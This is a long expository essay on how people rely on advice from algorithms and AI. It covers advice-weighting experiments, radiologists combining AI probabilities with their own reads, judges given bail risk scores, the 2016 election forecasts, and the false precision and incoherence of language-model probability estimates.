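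In the rounds with a single source of advice, two for each source, a fit across all players gave weights of 0.65 for the company AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. The 95% intervals mostly overlap, at 0.42 to 0.79 for the company AI and about 0.36 to 0.70 for the other two. Averaging each player's own weights reverses the order, with 0.38 for the company AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The fit gives more influence to wide gaps between a player's own estimate and the advice, so players apparently moved a larger share of the way across wide gaps when the company AI advised them. Each source also came with different tasks in a fixed order. The results therefore don't reliably show which label people prefer, or that people treat all three alike.

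The game is more informative about how people weigh several sources. When players saw estimates from both AI systems, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the company's system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first estimate. The two systems' combined weight of 0.65 was about the same as the company's system received when it was shown alone. That is sensible if the two systems draw on the same data, though nothing suggests that players reasoned this way.

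The use of advice also depends on whether people make the effort to get it. In some rounds, players could see the personal assistant's number only by typing a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty players never obtained it in ten such rounds. Measured weights describe people who have already seen the number, and even a small obstacle can keep many from seeing it.

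In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had extra information. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

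A constant weight on a model's estimate can equal the best weight on average and still be wrong every time. Suppose the shipping manager's model always has an error variance of 1. On mornings when she knows little, her own error variance is 4 and the best weight for the model is 0.8. On mornings when a union official has phoned her, her error variance is 0.25 and the best weight is only 0.2. If the two kinds of morning are equally common and she always gives the model a weight of 0.5, her average weight matches the average of the best weights. Yet every morning, the error variance of her final estimate is 56% higher than it need be.

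In a second experiment, telling participants which factors the algorithm used cut their error by 25%. They had evidently struggled partly because they couldn't tell what the algorithm had already taken into account. The manager has the same problem if there is no way to tell whether the model's 73% takes last week's union vote into account.

### More than a person's, or more than it deserves

The label experiments reasonably support the claim that people give more weight to a machine's advice than to a person's, at least on factual questions where they haven't seen the machine fail. The difference is modest. Using the weights from the photograph task, a manager who started at 40% and saw an estimate of 73% would move to about 50% if she thought it came from a colleague and about 55% if she thought it came from a model. However, only one of these experiments asked for probabilities, and the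 professionals in it discounted both sources.

Favouring an algorithm's advice over a person's doesn't necessarily mean giving it too much weight. Logg and colleagues tested this directly with 671 people, who made a visual estimate and learned where the advice came from. The human advice came from one person picked at random from 314, and the algorithm's was based on the estimates of all 314. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, the right weight for one other person's estimate is 0.5. An average of 314 estimates has 1/314 of the error variance, so its right weight is 314/315, or practically 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but fell much further short of the right weight for it.

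The standard is a little harsh, because the description didn't specify that the algorithm averaged the 314 estimates, so a cautious person might have wondered how it used them. But a weight of 0.34 would be right only if the algorithm's error variance were almost twice the participant's own, which is a strange assumption about a calculation from 314 people's answers.

Experiments like this one could hardly have found overweighting, though. When the advice is nearly perfect, the best weight is close to 1, so almost any weight people give it is too low. To detect overweighting, researchers have to include poor advice. Bogert and colleagues did so in their third experiment, where half of the advice was double the true count. People gave this bad advice 0.11 less weight than the correct answers under the crowd label and 0.14 less under the algorithm label. They penalised the algorithm more, but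 neither penalty is large for an error of 100%.

In the photograph task, people gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45. That is too low for an average of 415 guesses, but too high for a model whose error variance is more than about 1.2 times the user's own. People who treat every algorithm alike would give too little weight to the good model and too much to the bad one, and they can't tell which they have from the label "algorithm".

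## Radiologists and judges given a machine's estimate of risk

Radiologists and judges know their tasks far better than the volunteers who guessed strangers' weights knew theirs. They often have evidence that the machine lacks, and their mistakes have consequences. They may also know how a particular tool works and how accurate it is. Experiments show that radiologists can still misjudge how much to rely on a machine's estimate despite these advantages. The evidence on judges is harder to interpret.

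### A probability beside the X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. An AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays estimated the probability of several conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw these estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. For each condition, the radiologists marked a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

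Most of the radiologists saw each patient once, but 33 of them read the same 60 cases with and without each kind of information, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers estimate how each radiologist combined the AI's probability with her own.

Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with those five experts. The main results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases where the experts clearly favored one answer.

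The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy. The average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, and they spent 4% longer on each patient. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and made those who had been confident that a condition was absent less accurate. Someone who knows how good a piece of information is should never expect to do worse by seeing it, because she can always ignore it. The radiologists must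 therefore have been combining the AI's estimates with their own judgment badly.

### Counting the same shadow twice

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used a model based on odds, which are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that evidence occurs with the condition as without it. In logarithms, the model is

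log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

A rational radiologist would have b and d equal to 1, and her likelihood ratio would reflect only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 6 multiplied them by only about 1.6. This is under-reliance, which the researchers call "automation neglect". They use "automation bias" for giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own evidence, whereas the flight simulator researchers were concerned with people who stopped checking.

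The model fitted best on the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's probability as independent of their own evidence, even though both came largely from the same X-ray and so were not independent.

Suppose that 20% of patients like this one have a certain lung condition, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. The AI's estimate is also 60%, but it is based only on the same shadow. It gives her no new evidence, so she should stay at 60%. If she treats it as a separate finding, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by 6 again to reach 36 to 4, or 90%. Multiplying was correct for the shipping manager when she and her model had independent evidence of a strike.

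Double counting can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's estimate is 40%. Because that is above the 20% starting point, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise her own estimate from 60% to 80%. But if the AI's estimate already accounts for the shadow and is still only 40%, other evidence must have lowered it. If it reflects everything she saw and more, she should lower hers to 40%.

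With b and d at their estimated values, her final estimate would be about 65%. Giving the AI too little weight therefore reduces the error from double counting. In a case like this, persuading her to trust the AI more would make her less accurate unless she also stopped counting the shadow twice.

Double counting can also explain why the AI's middling probabilities did harm. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own on average, while the researchers' rational benchmark would have lowered them. The researchers also grouped the assessments by the expected effect of double counting. In 25% of assessments, it should move the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 23%, it should move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and average error rose by 0.042. In the other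 52%, it should move the radiologist in the right direction but perhaps too far, and average error rose by 0.032. Weighted by each group's share of assessments, these changes almost cancel out.

The researchers had not registered this modelling in advance, and the estimates don't show why radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists may have underestimated its accuracy, although the researchers had shown them its past performance and only 16% called it inaccurate in a later survey. The double counting is more surprising, because the researchers had explained in the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray.

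Some radiologists (48%) did improve with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Daniel Martin re-analysed the data and found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy. That makes sense, since the right weight to give the AI's estimate depends on the radiologist's own error as well as the AI's.

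Shared errors are a problem even for someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that such a person is sure to gain from an AI that is at least somewhat informative if the two don't tend to err in the same direction. If they do, the AI must be better, or the person's own judgment worse, for a gain to be guaranteed. In data from forecasting benchmarks, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models did tend to err in the same direction.

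Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray if radiologists kept combining information this way. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see the AI's estimate. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, the AI alone would read about half of the cases. The calculation assumes that training wouldn't change how radiologists use the AI, which the experiment didn't test.

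### A suggested category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was correct | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
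|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between correct and wrong suggestions, not between reading with and without help. The drop therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and some of the 12 images may have been harder. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

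Across the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, which would have made them right 70% of the time. They rejected some correct suggestions and failed to correct most of the wrong ones. Their main problem was telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, so simply relying less on the suggestions would not necessarily have helped them.

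Experience protected radiologists to some extent, whereas in the cockpit research more experienced pilots showed more automation bias. This is possibly because radiologists use their training to check a suggestion against an image, while pilots need little of theirs to check digits on a display. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that experience had a similar protective effect with brain scans. When an AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers gave the scan a clean rating in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study had only nine readers, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

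A suggested category may influence a radiologist more than a probability does because choosing a category is the decision she has to make. She can adopt "category 4" as it stands, but she still has to decide what to do about a 40% chance of disease.

A category also hides how uncertain the system's suggestion is. Category 4 on the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS scale covers any chance of cancer above 2% and below 95%, so a suggestion of category 4 looks the same whether the system's estimate is 5% or 90%. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said that showing the probability of each output might be a safeguard.

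That may stop people from adopting a wrong answer, but the X-ray experiment suggests it isn't enough. The radiologists in that experiment saw probabilities and did worse in the cases where the probabilities indicated uncertainty.

The two experiments also used different images and tools, and one used a real AI while the other planted errors, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to format alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists a numerical risk together with an explicit interpretation, so it can't separate the effects of the two formats. It counted an answer as automation bias when it matched an incorrect interpretation.

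### Radiologists in daily practice

Systems in use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. It did not increase the rate of cancers discovered between screening rounds. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews this trial alongside the mammogram experiment and treats the evidence of harm as much weaker than the evidence of benefit, because the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies. But the Swedish trial tested a whole screening process, so it doesn't show whether each radiologist gave the AI the right weight.

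Reliance can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year, and patient mortality did not change.

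The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check it less. Rates of agreement don't show which happened. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless these radiologists differed greatly in skill or in the patients they saw, some of them must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

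Long use of AI might also weaken a doctor's own judgement. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes could have contributed to the fall.

### Judges and bail scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what terms. Many courts now give the judge a score for the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again.

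In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, which began requiring risk assessment in bail decisions in 2011. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of people released before trial rose only a little, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes in bail eroded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson compared periods before and after the law, so other events could have influenced the results, but the gradual return suggests that even a legal requirement to consider a score may have only a temporary effect.

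A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner comparison. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied the Public Safety Assessment, which is based on a person's age and criminal history. It has two six-point scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge, with a recommendation on bail, only when the case number was even. The judge could ignore the recommendation.

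The published analysis covers 1,891 arrestees from the first year. The judge released 74.8% on a signature bond when there was no score and 74.4% when there was one. A signature bond is a promise to return without paying anything. The rates of missed court dates and new crimes also hardly differed. The trial was too small to rule out a change of about four percentage points in signature bonds in either direction. With the score, the share released on signature bonds rose from 79% to 84% for women and fell from 74% to 72% for men, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

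The scores could have influenced the judge's decisions even though the totals were similar. If the judge had demanded cash from 40 people and spared 40 others because of their scores, the totals would have stayed the same. The judge also had room to follow the recommendations more closely. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, found that in 20.7% of the cases without a score, the judge chose a signature bond although the algorithm would have recommended cash bail.

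The judge may also have had good reason to change decisions very little in response to the scores. Even without seeing them, the judge tended to be stricter with people the algorithm rated as riskier. A score calculated from someone's record adds little for a judge who already knows that record, and treating it as new evidence would count the same convictions twice. The judge also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family, none of which the algorithm used.

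The later analysis found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. The Wisconsin trial is therefore evidence that the judge relied little on the algorithm, but not that the judge should have relied on it more, because following the recommendations more closely would probably not have helped.

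Newer research mostly agrees that scores change decisions little. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Garrett and Monahan report in *Judging Risk* that judges vary widely in how they use risk assessments and are divided about their value at sentencing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts about their use of scores. In pretrial hearings, these judges cited scores selectively to justify harsher decisions, under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. A judge who cites a score may therefore have reached the decision without it, so counting how often judges mention scores would exaggerate the scores' influence.

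*Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the scores and the scores alone. The researchers recorded all the information available to the judges, which the Wisconsin researchers did not have. This matters because a judge who departs from a score may be ignoring good advice or using a fact the algorithm lacks.

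### What "high risk" can mean

A judge who sees a flag for violence does not see a probability and has to guess what the flag implies. In the Wisconsin trial, about 6% of the arrestees were involved in new violent crime. Suppose a tool flags one arrestee in five, and those it flags are three times as likely as the others to commit a violent crime. If the others have a chance of x, then

0.2 × 3x + 0.8 × x = 1.4x = 5.8%,

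so x is about 4% and the chance for a flagged person is about 12%. The tool is informative, and "high risk" is a fair description of someone with three times the risk of other arrestees. Yet about 88% of the people it flags would not commit a violent crime.

The label can therefore lead a judge to overreact even if she gives it little weight. Suppose she first puts the risk at 10% and takes "high risk" to mean 60%. If she moves her estimate only a fifth of the way toward 60%, she ends at 20%, well above the tool's estimate of 12%. Showing her the 12% could correct her overestimate.

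Words for probabilities are not much clearer. On the slider in the X-ray experiment, "possible" meant 50% to 70%, although many people would also call a 10% chance possible.

A recommendation also depends on an unstated value judgement, so a judge could fully accept the tool's estimate of the risk and still reasonably reject its recommendation. Suppose a defendant has a 12% chance of committing a crime that cash bail would prevent. Demanding bail is worthwhile only if the crime would be more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary demand, because there are 88 unnecessary demands for every 12 crimes prevented. Imai and colleagues found that the Wisconsin recommendations might be too severe unless new crimes are considered bad enough.

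### When professionals relied too much or too little

The clearest over-reliance occurred when a system gave inexperienced people a definite but wrong answer, as in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments. The system's good record just before the error may have contributed. The clearest under-reliance occurred when experts had their own opinion and saw an accurate probability, especially a very low probability that a condition was present. The national security professionals who discounted forecasting advice may also have relied on it too little.

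Double counting doesn't fit neatly into either category. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, yet its middling probabilities still pushed many of them in the wrong direction. The shipping manager could also double count if her own view and her model's estimate were both based only on the same union statement. She might take the model's 73% as confirmation and become more certain of a strike.

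## Election odds, decimal places and how exact a probability really is

A judge who reads that a defendant has a 12% chance of committing a violent crime doesn't have to guess what "high risk" means. But people can misread percentages too, and a percentage can look more exact than it is. Forecasts of US presidential elections show both problems clearly.

On the day Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election, the main statistical models all favoured Hillary Clinton, but their estimates of her chances varied widely. *Here Are 7 Electoral College Predictions for Tuesday* (Rhodan and Johnson, 2016) listed 71.8% from FiveThirtyEight, statistician Nate Silver's site, and 98% to 99% from Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium. The New York Times (2016) gave her 85%, and compared her chance of losing with that of a professional kicker missing a 37-yard field goal. FiveThirtyEight's final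 forecast that evening gave Trump 29%, compared with 18% in betting markets and 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1% in other models.

### Why the models disagreed

The models used largely the same polls. They differed mostly in how wrong they assumed the polls could be. If the possible results of a two-way race follow a bell curve, a candidate's chance of winning a majority is

P(win) = Φ((m − 50) / s),

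where m is the expected vote share in per cent, s is the standard deviation of the forecast's error, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A candidate expected to get 52% has a 69% chance of winning if s is 4 points, 84% if it is 2 points and 98% if it is 1 point. That is nearly the whole range of the 2016 odds, from a single vote estimate.

Choosing s is difficult. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) cites research showing that the total error of polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report. A modeller who relied on the reported error could therefore publish 98% when the right figure was 84%.

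Forecasters also have to decide how strongly polling errors are correlated across states. Suppose a candidate needs upsets in three states and has a 20% chance in each. The chance of winning all three is 0.8% if the errors are independent, but 20% if one error affects all three states equally. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) defended FiveThirtyEight partly on this ground, and noted that its adjustments to the polls had favoured Trump by about 1.5 points on average. Before the vote, Oxford Politics Blog had also attributed FiveThirtyEight's lower odds for Clinton, then 67%, partly to a smaller estimate of her lead. By contrast, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability* defends building the forecast on state polls, which the consortium considered more accurate, and warns that using national polls to fill in for slow state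 polls risks overcorrecting.

### What one election can show

Quanta Magazine (2016) wrote that the election result "made a mockery" of the forecasters. Silver defended his forecast by saying that a 30% chance is a pretty likely occurrence. He was right, since two coin tosses both come up heads 25% of the time, and people don't find that remarkable.

The defence works much less well for the other models. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance of winning, about twice the 15% given by The New York Times. A reader who had thought the two models equally credible should afterwards have favoured FiveThirtyEight by about 66% to 34%, so a single result barely distinguishes them. The result counts heavily against a model that gave Trump 1%, since the same reader should have favoured FiveThirtyEight over that model by 97% to 3%.

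If Clinton had won, the evidence would have been even weaker. Her victory was only 1.4 times as likely under a 99% forecast as under a 71% one, so it would have slightly favored the overconfident model, whose error would have gone unnoticed. She came close to winning, since Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one percentage point each.

It would take about 42 presidential elections, or 168 years, to put two standard errors between a forecaster who gives the favorite a 71% chance and one who gives an 85% chance. State forecasts can be checked against more outcomes, but the same polling error can affect many states at once, so fifty state results provide much less evidence than fifty independent tests would.

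The decimal in FiveThirtyEight's 71.8% chance for Clinton meant very little. The figure had fallen to 71% by the evening, and capable forecasters working from similar polls differed by 27 points. That disagreement is a better guide to how precisely anyone knew her chances than the number of decimal places.

### Reading a chance as a landslide

Westwood and colleagues tested how people interpret election odds. In their first study, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an imaginary Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views. Some saw A's projected vote share (between 45% and 55%), some saw A's chance of winning (between 13% and 87%), and some saw both. The researchers matched a 55% vote share to an 87% chance of winning.

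| Average answer | People who saw "55% of the vote" | People who saw "87% chance of winning" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected vote share | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Judged chance of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected something close to a landslide, although it corresponded to only 55% of the vote. Across all the projections, people who saw win probabilities were more certain about who would win, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet those who saw the 87% underestimated the chance itself. Assuming they started from 50%, their estimates moved only a little over halfway to 87%.

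Some people mistook the chance of winning for the vote share. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one point of it, but this confusion can't explain most of the effect. If 8.6% of those who saw an 87% chance answered that candidate A would get 87% of the vote, the others must still have expected A to get about 62.5% on average.

People who saw both the probability and the vote share gave estimates of A's chance even closer to 50% than people who saw only the probability. This suggests that many were moving their estimates towards the vote share instead of correcting for overconfidence. Lowering 87% to 70% could have been a sensible correction. Westwood and colleagues point out that forecasters usually understate polling error, and that people had just watched several of them fail in 2016.

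The two formats were also not quite equivalent. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1 point. With that margin, a candidate on 55% would be almost certain to win, whereas an 87% chance of winning implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Anyone who read the margin carefully should therefore have put the candidate's chance above 87%. But the margin made no difference to people's answers, so publishing one may do little to correct false precision.

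### Voting in a game

In the second study, 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game. Each player started with $15 and joined a team. Voting cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning, which the researchers had both chosen at random.

Players voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share, but it stayed within 10 points of even, which made its effect hard to measure. The estimated effects per percentage point were similar, at 0.17 for the chance of winning and 0.13 for the vote share. Win probabilities may affect voting more simply because they reach much larger numbers than vote shares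 for the same race.

The players seem to have judged roughly whether the race was still open; they were not calculating whether a vote would pay off. Turning a loss into a win was worth $4, so a $1 vote paid off only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, which is true only when the odds are very close to even. In a follow-up experiment, telling players their group had anywhere from about 32 to 512 members didn't change the effect.

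The effect in a game where everyone must pay to vote may be larger or smaller than the effect in a real election. In national surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, which is consistent with the game's result. But those people may also have differed from other respondents in other ways.

Westwood and colleagues also describe an incident suggesting that financial traders follow these numbers. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live model mishandled partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. The party's odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. If traders were copying the model, their error was much like that of the flight simulator students who followed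 wrong directives. But the traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them on their own.

### Does an exact number sound more confident?

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found in *Show Me the Numbers* that people take precise numbers as a sign of the speaker's confidence. This is often reasonable when the speaker is human. A colleague who puts the chance of a dock strike at 73% has probably worked something out, while one who says "about 70%" may be guessing. But software prints as many digits as its designer chose, whether it has fifty polls to work with or five, so people who make the same inference about a machine's estimate will mistake a formatting choice for a sign of confidence.

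Advisers may not need this appearance of confidence to be heard. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested a version of this idea in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, with 11 studies and 4,806 participants. People forecast uncertain events after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but they didn't penalise advisers for giving a probability or a range of outcomes, or for calling one event more likely than another. When they chose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

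The two findings are compatible. A forecaster who gives an estimate of 73% is unsure whether the strike will happen, but the precision can still make them seem sure of the figure. Gaertig and Simmons's results imply that a forecaster could give a range, or state separately how reliable the figure is, without putting people off. Both papers studied human advisers, so applying their findings to machines assumes that people would judge a machine in the same way.

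### When fine distinctions carry information

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and replaced the exact percentages with coarser values, matching verbal categories such as those recommended to intelligence analysts. Accuracy consistently fell, which is a good argument against rounding. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short horizons or the choice of scoring rule.

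This result was not inevitable, because rounding can also improve forecasts. Suppose that someone's forecasts between 65% and 75% are spread evenly, and a colleague rounds them all to 70%. If events forecast at 74% happen eight percentage points more often than those forecast at 66%, rounding worsens the average Brier score by about 0.0008. For a range of width w, the loss is w²/12. If the events happen equally often across the whole range, the extra digits are noise, and removing them improves the score by the same amount. Rounding does not change the average score when the true frequency rises by half a point for each point in the forecast.

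The losses that Friedman and colleagues measured mean that the forecasters' distinctions were largely real. But a word such as "likely" covers a wide range, so the finding supports separating 70% from 85% much more strongly than separating 70% from 73%. Many of the forecasts also concerned the same events, so there were far fewer independent outcomes than forecasts.

### How many outcomes a digit needs

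To check a single percentage against outcomes, someone has to collect many events that all received it. If the true rate is p, a gap of d amounts to two standard errors when the number of events is

n = 4p(1 − p) / d².

For a true rate of 70% and a stated 73%, n is about 930. The third column of the table shows d², the amount by which the wrong figure worsens the expected Brier score.

| Gap from a true rate of 70% | Resolved forecasts needed | Cost in Brier score |
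|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84 | 0.01 |
| 3 points | 933 | 0.0009 |
| 1 point | 8,400 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 points | 84 million | 0.00000001 |

Even with 930 forecasts, if the true rate were 73%, the observed rate would have only about an even chance of being more than two standard errors above 70%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,850 forecasts. Showing that a forecaster who says 73% has a better Brier score than one who says 70% takes about 3,500. The two get equal scores if the events happen 71.5% of the time, so the record has to distinguish 73% from 71.5%.

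Friedman and colleagues could detect the value of finer forecasts because they pooled forecasts at every percentage. A pooled test can show that a forecaster's distinctions are informative in general, even when nobody could confirm that a particular forecast of 73% should not have been 70%.

A three-point difference can change the shipping manager's decision, because her firm charters a spare ship above 72% and not below. But if the threshold is well chosen, a wrong decision near it costs little. Suppose a charter costs $72,000 and an unprotected strike costs $100,000. If the true chance of a strike is 73%, chartering saves $1,000 on average. If it is 70%, chartering wastes $2,000. False precision is more expensive when the threshold is arbitrary, because a wrong decision near it may then cost far more.

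### Two decimal places on request

Language models will give as many digits as a user asks for. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) used a prompt in November 2023 that told a forecasting assistant to behave like a superforecaster, a person selected for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The prompt included an instruction to distinguish "as many degrees of doubt as the problem permits but no more", and a few lines later it asked for probabilities to two decimal places. Distinguishing 73.42% from 73.43% by outcomes would take about 80 million resolved questions, so hardly any real problem permits that much precision.

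Users can see that such digits are unreliable by running the same question again, without knowing the outcome. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting system that its developers ran five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the five answers to a question averaged 4.1 percentage points with the model GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with its smaller version. The developers call the forecasts highly stable, which is fair for many purposes. Still, someone who received 73% could easily have received 69% or 77% by asking again.

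*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports results that sound more reassuring. A language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between survey responses rather than between repeated forecasts. But this share depends on how varied the questions are. If a set of probabilities has an overall standard deviation of 20 points, then 4% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 points between reruns, about the same as in the Polymarket test.

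Switching to a different model usually changes a probability estimate more than asking the same model again. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports generally large differences between the predictions of models given identical news and market data. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout differed more than almost any other pair, even though they belong to the same family. The 2016 election models disagreed in much the same way.

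The wording of the question can also change the answer. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, put 100 forecasting questions to four models from 2024, using 38 different prompts. With the plain question, forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points away from 50%. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, raised that average to 19.9 points, much like moving a forecast from 63% to 70% with no new information.

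The bolder forecasts were worse, with an average Brier score 0.030 higher than for the plain question. Another prompt, which had the models propose, evaluate and select answers, raised the score by 0.033. None of the 37 alternative prompts was reliably better than the plain question. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but a user who sees a single confident percentage still can't tell how much of that confidence came from the prompt.

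### Answers that contradict each other

Probabilities of related events must be consistent with each other. The simplest test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) checks whether the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite sum to about 100%. If a model gives a 60% chance that a strike will happen and a 50% chance that it won't, the two answers can't both be right. Lowering each by 5 points improves their combined Brier score by 0.005 whether or not the strike happens, so we can tell that the original answers were flawed before we know the outcome.

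Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, extended this to whole sets of questions. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can construct one against a set of probabilities exactly when they are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They put each question in a separate session and requested four decimal places on a scale from 0 to 1.

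In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a moderate fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a moderate rise and 0.8167 to either of the two. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. At those prices, a bettor could buy a bet paying $1 on each of the first two outcomes, sell a bet paying $1 on the third, and make about 3.3 cents however the stock moved. That is a profit of $0.011 per dollar across the $3 of bets.

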